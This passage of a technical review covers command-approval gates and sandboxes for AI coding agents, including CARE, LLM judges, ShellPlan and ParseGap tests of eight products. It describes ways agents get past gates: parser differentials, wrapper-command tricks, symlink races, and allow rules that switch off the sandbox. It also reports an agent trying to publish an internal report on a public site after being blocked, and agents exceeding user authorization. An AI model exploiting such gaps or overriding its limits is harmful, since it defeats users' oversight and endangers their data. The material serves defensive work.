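If reviewers performed like the testers, a gate that escalated every dangerous command to them and denied none would stop 13.6% of those commands. The same gate would get a perfect score in tests that count an escalation as a success.

Frequent prompts also lead users to weaken the policy. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python to run with any arguments, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

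Developers can limit what a hurried approval allows. When a user permanently approves a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. It offers permanent approval only if the prompt can show everything the approval would cover. Codex can suggest a rule when it asks for approval. OpenAI tells users to check the suggested prefix carefully, because a short prefix may cover far more than the command on the screen.

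The gate could use its parsed record to make prompts easier to read. A person can judge "Overwrites `todo.txt` in this project" faster than a long line of shell code. But clearer wording won't help much if there are dozens of prompts a day, so the gate should save them for commands where the decision depends on something only the person knows, such as whether a file still matters.

### Refusing and letting the model try again

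The gate can handle many unclear commands without a person by refusing them, returning the reason to the model and letting it find another way. In Anthropic's automatic mode, a wrongly blocked action usually means the model has to make one more attempt. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user. If nobody is there to answer, it ends the run. The limit keeps a compromised or overeager agent from trying variations until one passes.

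Refusals also have drawbacks, however. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of strict limits on 12 coding agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The agents attempted 89 terminal tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, they had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only a fixed list of websites.

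At that level, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all agents, and running costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate and cost only 21.4% more.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, so part of the loss was unavoidable. On the other 82, the average success rate still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failed runs reached the time limit, and most of the rest ended with a wrong solution. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied in detail, the median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a tool it couldn't download.

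In that study, the operating system enforced the limits, and the agents learned of them only through ordinary errors such as a refused connection. A command gate can return a more helpful message. For example, OpenAI recommends including an alternative in Codex rules that forbid a command, and Codex can show that alternative in the refusal. Such messages may prevent much of the wasted effort, though the study didn't test this.

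A workaround can also be more dangerous than the action it replaces. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic judge blocked the second attempt. A gate therefore has to check each retry as strictly as the original command instead of treating it as a sign of cooperation.

### How CARE scores a command

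CARE handles unclear commands by adding up evidence of danger. It brings in a language model only when the total falls between two thresholds. After the normalizer has rewritten the command, CARE calculates four scores between 0 and 1:

| Evidence | How CARE sets the score | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program does | A base score for its type, plus additions for risky options | Reading 0; unfamiliar program 0.35; network transfer 0.40; destruction 1.00 | 0.3 |
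| Which files it touches | The highest score among its paths | Reading a system file 0.10; writing one 0.70; reading stored login keys 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Known attack patterns | The strongest match among 139 rules | Rules from public catalogs count for more than handwritten ones | 0.3 |
| Shell structure | The most serious construct | Ordinary pipe 0.05; embedded command 0.30; pipe into an interpreter 1.00 | 0.1 |

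The total is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = 0.3\,s_{\text{program}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{path}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pattern}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and denies those that score 0.35 or more. The running example should score only 0.005, for its ordinary pipe, so CARE would allow it, but ShellPlan escalates it.

When a command's total score is in the middle band, CARE first looks for decisive evidence, such as a write to a protected path or a strong match with a rule from a public catalog, and denies the command if it finds any. Otherwise, it sends the command, the total score, and the rules that matched to a language model. The model must answer with one word and is instructed to block the command if it is unsure.

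One harmless `rsync` command that reached the model copied a project's build to another server. The network transfer scored 0.40 and a rule about copying between computers scored 0.75, for a weighted total of $0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.345$. This was just below the threshold for automatic denial, and the model allowed the command.

Unlike taking the strictest verdict, adding scores means that a lack of other evidence can dilute a serious finding. No single score can reach 0.35. An unfamiliar program adds only $0.3 \times 0.35 = 0.105$, so CARE allows it unless something else looks suspicious.

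Liu and colleagues tested a stricter threshold with the language model turned off and every command in the middle band blocked. Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 75.91% to 96.82%. It also raised the share of harmless commands blocked from 1.82% to 23.10%. Unfamiliar programs and simple network transfers, which score 0.105 and 0.12, probably account for much of this increase. Escalating unknown commands would therefore catch many more attacks but also cause many more interruptions.

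### How well CARE works

The main test had 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless. Liu and colleagues kept variants of the same command together, so that none had some versions in the tuning set and others in the test set. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of dangerous commands that a checker catches with the share of its blocks that are correct:

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | F1 | Average time |
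|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns (regex) | 17.27% | 0% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

CARE did clearly better than the alternatives on this test. The comparison with text patterns somewhat favors CARE, since the text-pattern checker had 22 rules, while CARE has 139 and a list of about 250 programs. The language model made little difference. It judged only 23 commands and changed the verdict on three, all harmless `rsync` commands, so the improvement could be chance.

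Liu and colleagues also removed parts of CARE to find out which ones mattered. F1 fell by only 1.79 points without the syntax layer, but by 26.68 without the layer that classifies programs, 16.95 without the path layer and 9.50 without the known patterns. For ordinary dangerous commands, knowledge of programs and files therefore seems to matter far more than a detailed parse. The results don't show that a gate can work without a good parser, because most of the test commands weren't designed to exploit parsing differences, and the normalizer still unwrapped and rewrote them before the other layers scored them.

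CARE did worse than the text patterns in another test, which used 123 snippets from Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code, paired with harmless commands. CARE reached an F1 of 66.33%, compared with 81.52% for the text patterns. The snippets often contain standard destructive phrases, which a simple text search finds easily.

The language model made CARE less effective in a test of 600 commands that another copy of the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had written in response to requests for attacks. Liu and colleagues ran the commands in a sandbox and counted those that passed the checker and executed successfully. Without a checker, 74.83% ran successfully. CARE lowered this to 37.33% without the language model and 52.50% with it. The model can only release commands that CARE would otherwise block, so the published rates imply that it released 92 commands, 91 of which ran successfully.

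Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been lenient because it judged commands in its own style. They didn't test a judge from another model family, so it isn't clear how much of the problem would remain. Successful execution is also only a rough measure of harm. Even so, the result is a reason not to let a model release blocked commands when the agent may be under attack, and CARE without the model is safer in that case.

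### What false alarms do at realistic rates

Two in five commands in the main test were dangerous. In ordinary use the share is surely much lower, which makes even a small false-positive rate important. Liu and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous:

- Of the 100 dangerous commands, CARE catches about 76 and misses 24.
- Of the 9,900 harmless commands, it blocks about 90.

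CARE therefore blocks 166 commands, and only 46% of those blocks are correct. Without its language model, it would block about 180 harmless commands, and only 30% of its blocks would be correct. In general, if $p$ is the share of commands that are dangerous, $d$ the share of those that the gate catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of correct blocks is:

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the share of blocked commands that are dangerous falls to about 8%. Someone reviewing these blocks will find that nearly all are false alarms and may start approving the commands by habit, as the testers seem to have done.

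The same arithmetic shows why it matters how escalated commands are handled. Suppose a stricter gate escalates all 100 dangerous commands and 7% of the harmless ones, roughly ShellPlan's rate in Li's test, producing about 800 prompts. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would stop only 14 of the 100, far fewer than CARE's 76. If the gate instead refuses all 800 and lets the model try again, it stops all 100 but causes about 700 unnecessary retries. This comparison is rough because the two gates' rates come from different collections of commands, but it suggests that a strict gate is much more useful when it usually refuses commands instead of prompting a reviewer.

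### Using a language model as the judge

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can consider whether the user asked for the action. CARE's judge can't do this because CARE never receives the user's prompt. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic gives the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's own explanations, which could sway the judge toward approval, and tool results, where an attacker could plant instructions.

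The judge works in two stages. The first, a quick yes-or-no check with instructions to block when in doubt, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff. A slower second check reconsiders everything the first one blocked, which lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4%. But the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. That share is based on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

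In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports a similar disagreement, in which a model treated background information as permission and a human reviewer did not.

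*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell when an operation is authorized. It uses 50 scenarios, each with four sets of evidence, two that authorize the operation and two that don't. For instance, a refund is acceptable while an employee has authority to issue it but forbidden once that authority is withdrawn. Because the operation stays the same, a judge that always approves or always refuses gets half the cases wrong. Two of the eight judges answered all 160 test cases correctly. A model trained to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, so a general safety filter is a poor substitute for a judge that follows the policy.

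A larger test used 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules, and the judges differed widely:

| Judge | Correct | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Permitted requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | 656 |

A gate with formal rules like these doesn't need a model, because ordinary policy software computed the correct answers. The test still shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

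Requiring a second judge's approval as well can prevent mistakes but also block a lot of legitimate work. When Jing and colleagues put GPT-OSS Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B, the pair avoided the one wrong approval but refused 171 more permitted requests. Taking the strictest verdict works well when each rule is accurate, but every unreliable judge added brings its own false alarms.

A judge that fails to give usable decisions can also look safe. When asked for a detailed structured answer, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. The gate blocked every one of these, so almost no forbidden operations ran, but most permitted ones didn't run either. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer usable. Blocking is the right response to an unreadable answer, but the gate should log these blocks separately from real refusals. Otherwise its developers may mistake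 a formatting fault for good security.

Some evidence suggests that a model judge also helps against prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without that mode, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much Claude Code's judge helps.

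These results support letting the model settle commands that the policy leaves open, but not letting it overturn a deny rule. Claude Code does this by applying the user's deny rules before it consults the judge.

Even an accurate judge can miss harm that no single action reveals. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gave nine models an agent's actions one at a time. All nine blocked an obvious violation in every trial, but eight never blocked a leak that could be detected only by comparing two runs of the agent. When the same models received both runs together, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials and the ninth in 17. CARE also judges each command separately, so an agent could download a file, make it executable and run it in three separate commands without CARE connecting them. A gate can catch such sequences only if it keeps a record of earlier actions, including which files came from the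 internet, and uses it when judging the next command.

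## Running exactly what was approved

A gate that parses a command and then passes it to a shell protects the user only if the shell builds the same structure that the gate checked. It is safer for the application to keep the approved structure and run that.

It can write a new command from the gate's record, with every word quoted, and pass that to the shell. This is the rewrite-and-forward arrangement, which depends on correct quoting. Alternatively, it can start each program directly from the approved argv, without a shell.

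GitHub's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) describes a fault in OpenClaw's approval gate. The gate looked inside a wrapper command, found a harmless program and approved the command. OpenClaw then ran the original wrapper, which interpreted its arguments differently from the gate. Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw has instead checked a planned argv and used that same argv to start the program or rebuild the text for a shell.

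ShellPlan, Li's experimental gate, does without a shell altogether.

### How ShellPlan runs a command

1. **Compile the text.** ShellPlan turns the command into a plan and escalates anything outside its subset of Bash. An embedded command becomes a smaller plan inside the larger one.
2. **Check the whole plan.** If any simple command fails, including an embedded one, no part of the command runs.
3. **Expand the words.** ShellPlan does this when a command's turn comes, and stops if the value of an unquoted variable contains a wildcard.
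4. **Check the results.** It checks the finished argv, and each redirected file as it opens it.
5. **Start the program.** It uses `execve`, the system call that starts a program from a file and an argv.

`execve` doesn't interpret operators, quotation marks or variables, so a `|` inside an argument reaches the program as an ordinary character. The drawback is that ShellPlan has to do the rest of the shell's work itself. It connects pipelines, passes on environment variables, and has its own versions of `echo` and `pwd`.

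Under a read-only policy, the running example, `grep -rn "TODO" src | sort > todo.txt`, fails at step 2 because of its redirection. ShellPlan has not yet started `grep` or opened `todo.txt`, so any older list in that file is unchanged. The model can retry without the redirection, using `grep -rn "TODO" src | sort`, which returns the sorted lines to it directly.

Under a workspace-write policy, which lets redirections write inside the project, ShellPlan checks that `todo.txt` is in the project and outside the folders where Git keeps its data. If the file already exists, it must have only one name, because a hard link could make it the same file as one elsewhere on the disk. If `todo.txt` were a symbolic link to the user's shell settings, ShellPlan would refuse the command.

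Nothing in the example needs expanding, so the argvs remain `["grep", "-rn", "TODO", "src"]` and `["sort"]`. ShellPlan opens `todo.txt`, checks the open file and only then empties it. It connects the output of `grep` to `sort` and the output of `sort` to the file.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The first, *single interpretation*, concerns which programs can start. Suppose the text $s$ compiles to the plan $P$, and $P$ passes the check in step 2. Then, in simplified notation:

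$$\mathrm{started}(s) \subseteq \mathrm{checked}(P) \cup \mathcal{H}$$

Here $\mathrm{started}(s)$ is the set of commands ShellPlan starts directly, and $\mathrm{checked}(P)$ is the set of commands in the plan that passed every check. $\mathcal{H}$ is a short, fixed list of read-only probes ShellPlan runs for itself, for example to read a project's Git settings. If the text doesn't compile or the plan fails, ShellPlan starts only these probes and opens none of the redirected files. In either case, no part of $s$ reaches a shell.

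The proof uses induction on the plan's height. ShellPlan starts programs in only one part of its code, after the checks. An embedded plan is always smaller than the plan that contains it, so the claim holds for a plan if it holds for all smaller ones.

This theorem doesn't guarantee that ShellPlan parses a command as Bash would. But even when ShellPlan misparses a command, it runs the same parsed version that it checked, so a parser differential can cause a wrong result but can't let an unchecked command through.

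The second theorem, *effect containment*, limits what an approved plan can do, provided that every program in it has a utility specification. Each process must be an approved command, one of the probes or a helper that trusted settings call for. Each file written must be a redirection target that passed the checks, a temporary file from `sort` or Git's refreshed index. The theorem needs two assumptions:

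- **The rest of the machine is trustworthy.** The attacker controls only files inside the project and text that the agent reads. Programs, settings and environment variables from outside the project are safe.
- **Programs follow their specifications.** A program that receives permitted arguments doesn't write other files or start other programs, apart from the exceptions above.

The first assumption can fail during ordinary work. If a person approves installing a package, the installer may replace programs or change settings outside the project. The second assumption depends on how real software behaves. Li's tests of command options and Git settings support it for particular versions, but it would fail if a malicious file exploited a bug in one of the programs.

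The proofs also describe a model, so the code may still contain mistakes. Li reviewed successive versions of ShellPlan line by line and tested them with generated input. Li found 15 faults in the first round and 18 more in the second, of which eight and six, respectively, were security problems. In the third round, none of 21 working attacks got past ShellPlan under its two read-only policies.

In the third round, with project writes permitted, ShellPlan failed to recognize one unusual form of Git folder and let a command change the settings inside it. Li then ran 52 commands to see whether an attacker could exploit this. Bash ran attacker-chosen programs in 20 cases, but ShellPlan ran none because its other Git checks stopped them.

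### Changes while a command waits for approval

In a *check-to-use race*, a file changes after the gate has checked it and before the program uses it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers devoted to such races in AI agents. The first was *Mind the Gap* (2025). The second found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page may change after the agent plans an action and before it acts. There is little research on how often such races affect coding agents, but OpenClaw's advisories show that they do occur.

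The longest delay usually comes when the gate asks a person for approval, because minutes may pass before the command runs. OpenClaw had three faults of this kind:

- **The folder could change.** GitHub's *GHSA-F7WW-2725-QVW2* (2026) describes how a command approved for one folder could run in another. The folder's path stayed the same, but a symbolic link in that path could change. Version 2026.2.26 fixed this by preparing an unchangeable plan when it asks for approval.
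- **The script could change.** In GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), the approved argv named a script file, and someone could rewrite the file before it ran. The argv was still exactly what the person had approved.
- **The argv could change.** GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could approve one argv for a shell wrapper and build a different one to run. NIST's *CVE-2026-53822* (2026) lists versions before 2026.5.18 as affected.

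The third fault remained for months after OpenClaw began storing plans. A stored plan helps only if every part of the application that runs commands uses it.

In OpenClaw's current design, described in *Exec approvals*, the approval record contains the folder, the exact argv and, where they apply, the environment variables and the program's full path. When the person approves, OpenClaw runs the stored plan, and it rejects the run if the caller has changed the command or folder in the meantime. For a script, it also tries to identify the file and refuses to run it if the contents have changed. If it can't identify exactly one file, it doesn't offer approval.

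OpenClaw calls this last protection "best-effort" because a script can load other files that the gate doesn't track. The approval system is also off by default for commands on the host computer.

### Opening files without a race

What a path points to can also change in the much shorter time between checking the path and opening the file. As Neil (2025) explains in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a program can resolve every symbolic link in a path and confirm that the result is inside a permitted folder. But if an attacker then replaces one of the folders in the path with a link, the program follows that link when it opens the file. The attacker could be a background process that the agent started earlier.

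The defense is to open the path one step at a time. To write `notes/week1/todo.txt`, a gate would:

1. Open the project folder and keep it open. The open handle refers to the folder itself, so renaming or replacing the folder doesn't affect it.
2. Open `notes` from that handle, refuse it if it is a link, and check that it is the same folder as before.
3. Open `week1` from the handle to `notes` in the same way.
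4. Open `todo.txt` from the handle to `week1` without emptying it. Refuse it if it is a link, a device or a file with more than one name.
5. Empty the file and give the program the open handle instead of the path.

The gate has to check every step because the usual Linux option for refusing links, `O_NOFOLLOW`, applies only to the last name in a path. A newer Linux call, *openat2(2)*, can refuse any path that leaves a given folder or contains a link. Its manual page warns against refusing links everywhere, because they are common and harmless software would fail. The Go programming language has a similar feature that works on several operating systems. Neil notes that it can be slow on deeply nested paths and doesn't stop a path from crossing into another file system mounted inside the folder. Creating such a mount requires administrator rights.

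ShellPlan opens redirected files step by step. Li tested this by having it try to write to a folder 1,000 times while another process kept swapping that folder with a link to somewhere outside the project. No write landed outside the project, but 741 attempts ended in unhandled errors because the folder disappeared during a check. ShellPlan deliberately stopped only 31 attempts, and the rest either wrote inside the project or failed with ordinary path errors. A finished product should turn the unhandled errors into clear refusals.

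This protection covers only the files that ShellPlan opens itself. In the example, `grep` opens the files in `src` after the gate has finished checking. Linux can pause a program's system call while another process inspects it, so a supervising process could intercept those requests too. But the Linux manual page for *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns against enforcing policy by inspecting a call and then letting it continue, because the program's memory, including the path, can change during the pause. The supervisor can instead open the file itself and hand the program the open handle, so that the same component checks and performs the action, as in ShellPlan.

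### Attacks stopped and work lost

Li tested ShellPlan under read-only policies on 4,174 commands that have a prohibited effect when Bash runs them, and it admitted none. It also admitted none of eight further attacks from a public catalog of programs that attackers misuse, and none of 207 that AI models produced while trying to break it.

These are strong results, but many of the 4,174 test cases are variants of the same idea, because templates and automatic mutations produced 3,653 of them. A gate that refused everything would also score zero, so the results mean little without a measure of how much useful work the gate allows.

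A second test measured both. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks under four conditions: without a gate, with Roo Code's gate, with a language model as judge, and with ShellPlan. All three gates had the same basic permissions. Nobody was available to approve commands, so an escalated command failed, but the model could then try something else.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
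|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

With 90 attempts, ShellPlan's true failure rate on attacks like these could still be as high as about 4%. In a larger test, again none of the 250 attacks succeeded, although the agents tried to carry out 208 of them. Without a gate, 146 of 250 attacks succeeded. Li ran the two conditions at different times on separate but identical machines, so the comparison is slightly less controlled.

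The judge let a few attacks through but allowed more useful work than ShellPlan did. It also took about six seconds per task, partly because it ran on a remote server. A developer could combine the two by sending the judge only the commands that ShellPlan escalates. Any command the judge approved would lose ShellPlan's guarantees, though, unless the application could still run it without a shell.

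ShellPlan reduced completion of harmless tasks mostly among the smaller models. With ShellPlan, the six frontier models completed 56 of 60 harmless tasks, compared with all 60 without a gate. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33. The frontier models completed every standard development task, and all four of their failures were on tasks that asked for unsupported shell features. ShellPlan stopped at least one command in 54 harmless runs, and the models still finished the task in 36 of them.

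In the recorded agent runs, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps from agents fixing bugs but none of 108 from OpenHands, whose commands all begin with `cd`. To support `cd`, ShellPlan would have to track the current folder through a plan so that it checks later paths relative to that folder. Li considers this a clear next step.

In a test of 20 ordinary changes to project files, ShellPlan's workspace-write mode also allowed only two, or four under a broader policy. The mode permits redirections, but the utility specifications still prevent programs from changing files through their arguments. An agent that uses ShellPlan therefore needs a separate tool for editing files.

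### When the output differs from Bash

A gate that replaces the shell can also introduce errors. On the recordings of agents fixing bugs, ShellPlan's output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons. From a more varied collection of 1,523 Bash commands paired with English descriptions, ShellPlan admitted 434, and 407 of those matched exactly. Most of the other 27 differed for harmless reasons, such as output that varies between runs or exceeds ShellPlan's size limit. ShellPlan stopped five partway with an explicit refusal.

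One difference was a real error. When a command embedded in a pipeline tried to read the pipeline's data, ShellPlan gave it empty input, so part of the output was missing. Li found another small error in how ShellPlan prints the current folder when the folder's path begins with two slashes.

Neither error breaks the policy, but an agent might trust the incorrect output. If a search wrongly returns nothing, for example, the agent may conclude that a function is unused and delete it. An explicit refusal is better than a wrong answer, so such a gate should support a feature only if its developers have tested it against the real shell.

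### Why approval should not loosen the sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can do even if the gate wrongly approves it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs started by a command inherit its limits, which matters most for commands such as `npm test` that run the project's own code.

If approval switches the sandbox off, one mistake by the gate defeats both protections. Suppose the gate wrongly approves a share $g$ of harmful commands, and the sandbox fails to contain a share $b$ of those. The share that does damage is:

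$$gb \text{ with the sandbox on}, \qquad g \text{ with the sandbox off}$$

A very good sandbox makes $b$ close to zero, and that benefit disappears entirely when the sandbox is off.

In Li's tests of Codex, the read-only sandbox alone prevented lasting changes to files in all 116 cases across three sets of attacks. When Li added rules that allowed common inspection programs, those rules approved 61 of the 116 commands, which removed the sandbox for them. Li confirmed in live runs that the sandbox did not start.

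OpenAI documents this behavior, and some useful commands do need more access than the sandbox gives them. For example, one of OpenAI's own rules, published in its account of using Codex, lets the agent view proposed code changes on GitHub, which requires a network connection. But a command that needs the network doesn't also need permission to write anywhere on the disk.

A rule would be safer if it set separately whether a command may run without a prompt and what extra access the command gets. It should grant no extra access by default. In Codex, users can already make a narrower exception for files by adding particular folders that the agent can write to, while keeping the rest of the sandbox. A similar exception for particular hosts would cover many of the commands that need a network connection.

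### Why a sandbox alone is not enough

A read-only sandbox, like the one that stopped every write in those tests, is a simple and strong choice for an agent that only answers questions about code. But most coding agents have to change files, and a sandbox that permits this doesn't distinguish useful changes from destructive ones, so these agents need a gate as well.

Li tested this with Codex's sandbox set to allow writes inside the project. The sandbox blocked all eight attempts to alter Git's data and every write outside the project. It allowed all 20 ordinary changes to project files, as that setting is meant to. Some of those 20 commands delete source files, which could harm a user as much as a write outside the project.

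The two controls have different weaknesses:

| Event | Sandbox that permits project writes | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| A test writes outside the project | Stops it | Can't predict it if the policy allows the test command |
| A command deletes the project's source files | Allows it | Escalates it |
| The gate overlooks a harmful option | Limits the damage | Runs the command |
| An allowed program reads a private key | Stops it only if the limits cover reading | May allow it |

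Neither reliably prevents theft of private data unless someone configures it to do so. A sandbox can hide private files and block the network, and it applies those limits to every program the agent starts. For an agent that runs project code, these limits are probably more useful than further work on the gate.

Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex, with Codex's own shell tool turned off. Five attacks that had succeeded against Codex's allow rules now failed. ShellPlan ran its commands under a restricted user account but outside Codex's sandbox, so this test doesn't measure how well ShellPlan and the sandbox work together.

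The test did expose a problem that a command gate can't fix. When Codex started in an untrusted project, it ran Git to check the project's status before the model had done anything. Git then ran a program specified in the project's settings, outside the sandbox. Li is withholding the details until OpenAI fixes the fault. In the test, Li prevented it by isolating the Git settings that Codex used at startup. Agent developers therefore also need to sandbox the commands that the application runs on its own behalf.

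## Testing a command gate against a real shell

Developers who misunderstand a shell rule are likely to make the same mistake in their gate and in its tests. A real shell is an independent reference. In *differential testing*, a tester gives the same input to two programs and looks for differences in their behavior. Compiler developers, for example, run one generated program through several compilers and compare the results.

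A gate returns a verdict and a shell runs programs, so their outputs aren't comparable. The tester instead compares the verdict with what the command does in the shell.

### How one test works

ParseGap, the framework that Li built to study eight coding agents, tests each command in five steps:

1. It resets the project folder in a Linux container with no network connection.
2. It passes the command to the product's own unmodified checker and records the verdict. A rewritten copy of the checker might not have the same faults.
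3. It runs the command in Bash 5.2, whatever the verdict was.
4. It records the effects. A tracing tool logs every program that starts, and a comparison of file hashes finds changes in the project. ParseGap also watches two locations outside the project.
5. It compares the effects with the policy. If the policy prohibits at least one of them, the command is *active*. An active command that the checker allowed is a violation.

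Suppose the policy is read-only and the command is the running example, `grep -rn "TODO" src | sort > todo.txt`. ParseGap would find that the command started `grep` and `sort`, which the policy permits, and created `todo.txt`, which the policy prohibits. The command is active, so a gate fails the test if it returns *allow* and passes if it returns *ask* or *deny*.

The miss rate is the share of active commands that the gate allows:

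$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{active commands allowed}}{\text{all active commands}}$$

Inert commands, such as the example without its closing quotation mark, must be left out of both numbers, because they do no harm whether the gate allows or refuses them. Suppose a gate allows 20 of 100 active commands, a miss rate of 20%. Adding 100 inert commands to the test would change the measured rate to 10% if the gate refused them all, or to 60% if it allowed them all. Of Li's 4,546 candidate attacks, 372 were inert, and 315 of those came from automatic mutation.

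The method has limitations. Each command runs on one machine in one state, so a command whose effect depends on a variable or an existing file may do something different elsewhere. ParseGap doesn't count reading a private file as a violation. Comparing files before and after a run can also miss changes that involve newly created files, which happened in 3 of 117 runs when Jing used the technique.

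### What the eight agents allowed

Li's six attack suites test different parts of a gate. The last column gives the lowest and highest miss rates among the eight agents under a read-only policy:

| Suite | Candidates | Active | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from published advisories | 34 | 33 | 6.1–63.6% |
| Combinations of shell syntax | 420 | 405 | 1.5–55.8% |
| Attacks written from templates | 1,007 | 968 | 0.9–45.9% |
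| Automatic mutations | 3,000 | 2,685 | 3.6–48.7% |
| Allowed programs that write files or start others | 57 | 55 | 16.4–85.5% |
| Changes to project files and Git data | 28 | 28 | 14.3–96.4% |

The syntax and program suites are the most useful to compare, because the first mainly tests the parser and the second tests what the gate knows about each program's arguments:

| Agent | Parser | Syntax cases allowed | Program cases allowed |
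|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | tree-sitter-bash | 1.5% | 36.4% |
| Codex | tree-sitter-bash | 3.0% | 70.9% |
| OpenCode | tree-sitter-bash | 3.7% | 74.5% |
| Gemini CLI | tree-sitter-bash | 4.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen Code | tree-sitter-bash | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Continue | Hand-written | 3.7% | 16.4% |
| Cline | Text patterns and tokens | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Roo Code | shell-quote with rewrites | 55.8% | 74.5% |

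Four of the five gates that use tree-sitter-bash allowed at most 4% of the syntax cases, far fewer than Cline or Roo Code. But three of those four allowed more than 70% of the program cases, about as many as Roo Code. A full syntax tree seems to help a lot with shell syntax but hardly at all with program options.

Qwen Code scored badly on syntax despite using the same parser. Its first check correctly detected embedded commands and returned *ask*, but a user's allow rule could then change that to *allow*. A developer who looked only at the score might have replaced a working parser. Li is withholding the exact configuration that triggers the override until a fix is available.

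Li also ran the attacks under two other policies: a shorter allowlist with some deny rules, meant for everyday development, and a broad allowlist combined with a denylist. On the template attacks, six of the eight agents allowed more commands under the broad policy than under either of the others. Qwen Code's rate rose from 43.3% to 87.0%, and Codex's from 2.1% to 7.2%. The rates for Cline and Continue didn't change. Li kept the set of active commands from the read-only policy, so some of the commands allowed under the broad policy may have been ones that policy was meant to permit.

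Because many of the attacks are variants of one another, Li also grouped the failures by cause and found 17:

- seven parser differentials
- one error in the precedence of rules
- five gaps in the handling of program arguments, environment variables or redirections
- two faults in sandboxing or in classifying dangerous commands
- two default settings that allowed too much

A list of causes is more useful to developers than a percentage because each cause needs its own repair.

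Ten of the eleven agents in Adversa AI's earlier GuardFall survey failed to close the gap between what the guard checks and what the shell runs, according to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*. Only Continue passed, though it allowed 9 of the 55 program cases in Li's later tests.

### From the checker to the whole product

Even if a checker fails in isolation, another part of the product may still stop the command. To test for this, Li first replaced the model with fixed replies in four of the agents, so that each received exactly the intended command. All 28 tests changed files as predicted. Fixed replies suit routine testing because they cost almost nothing and remove the model's randomness.

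Li then ran all eight products with two real models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For each model, Li ran 28 control tests to check that the product allowed a harmless command or blocked one that its rules clearly forbade. All 56 controls passed, so the gates were working.

Seven of the products had rules that should have restricted the agent. Of the 66 trials under those rules, 56 produced the prohibited effect (32 of 33 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). In six of the other ten, the model refused to run anything. In two, the model changed the command and the new version needed approval. A gate blocked the intended command only twice, both times because Qwen Code checks file edits separately.

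Most of the difference between the models therefore came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declining the request, not from better protection. Counting every harmless outcome as a success for the gate would have credited the gate with the model's refusals. Li also asked the models directly to run the test commands, so the results show that the faults can be triggered in complete products, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

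### Independent results

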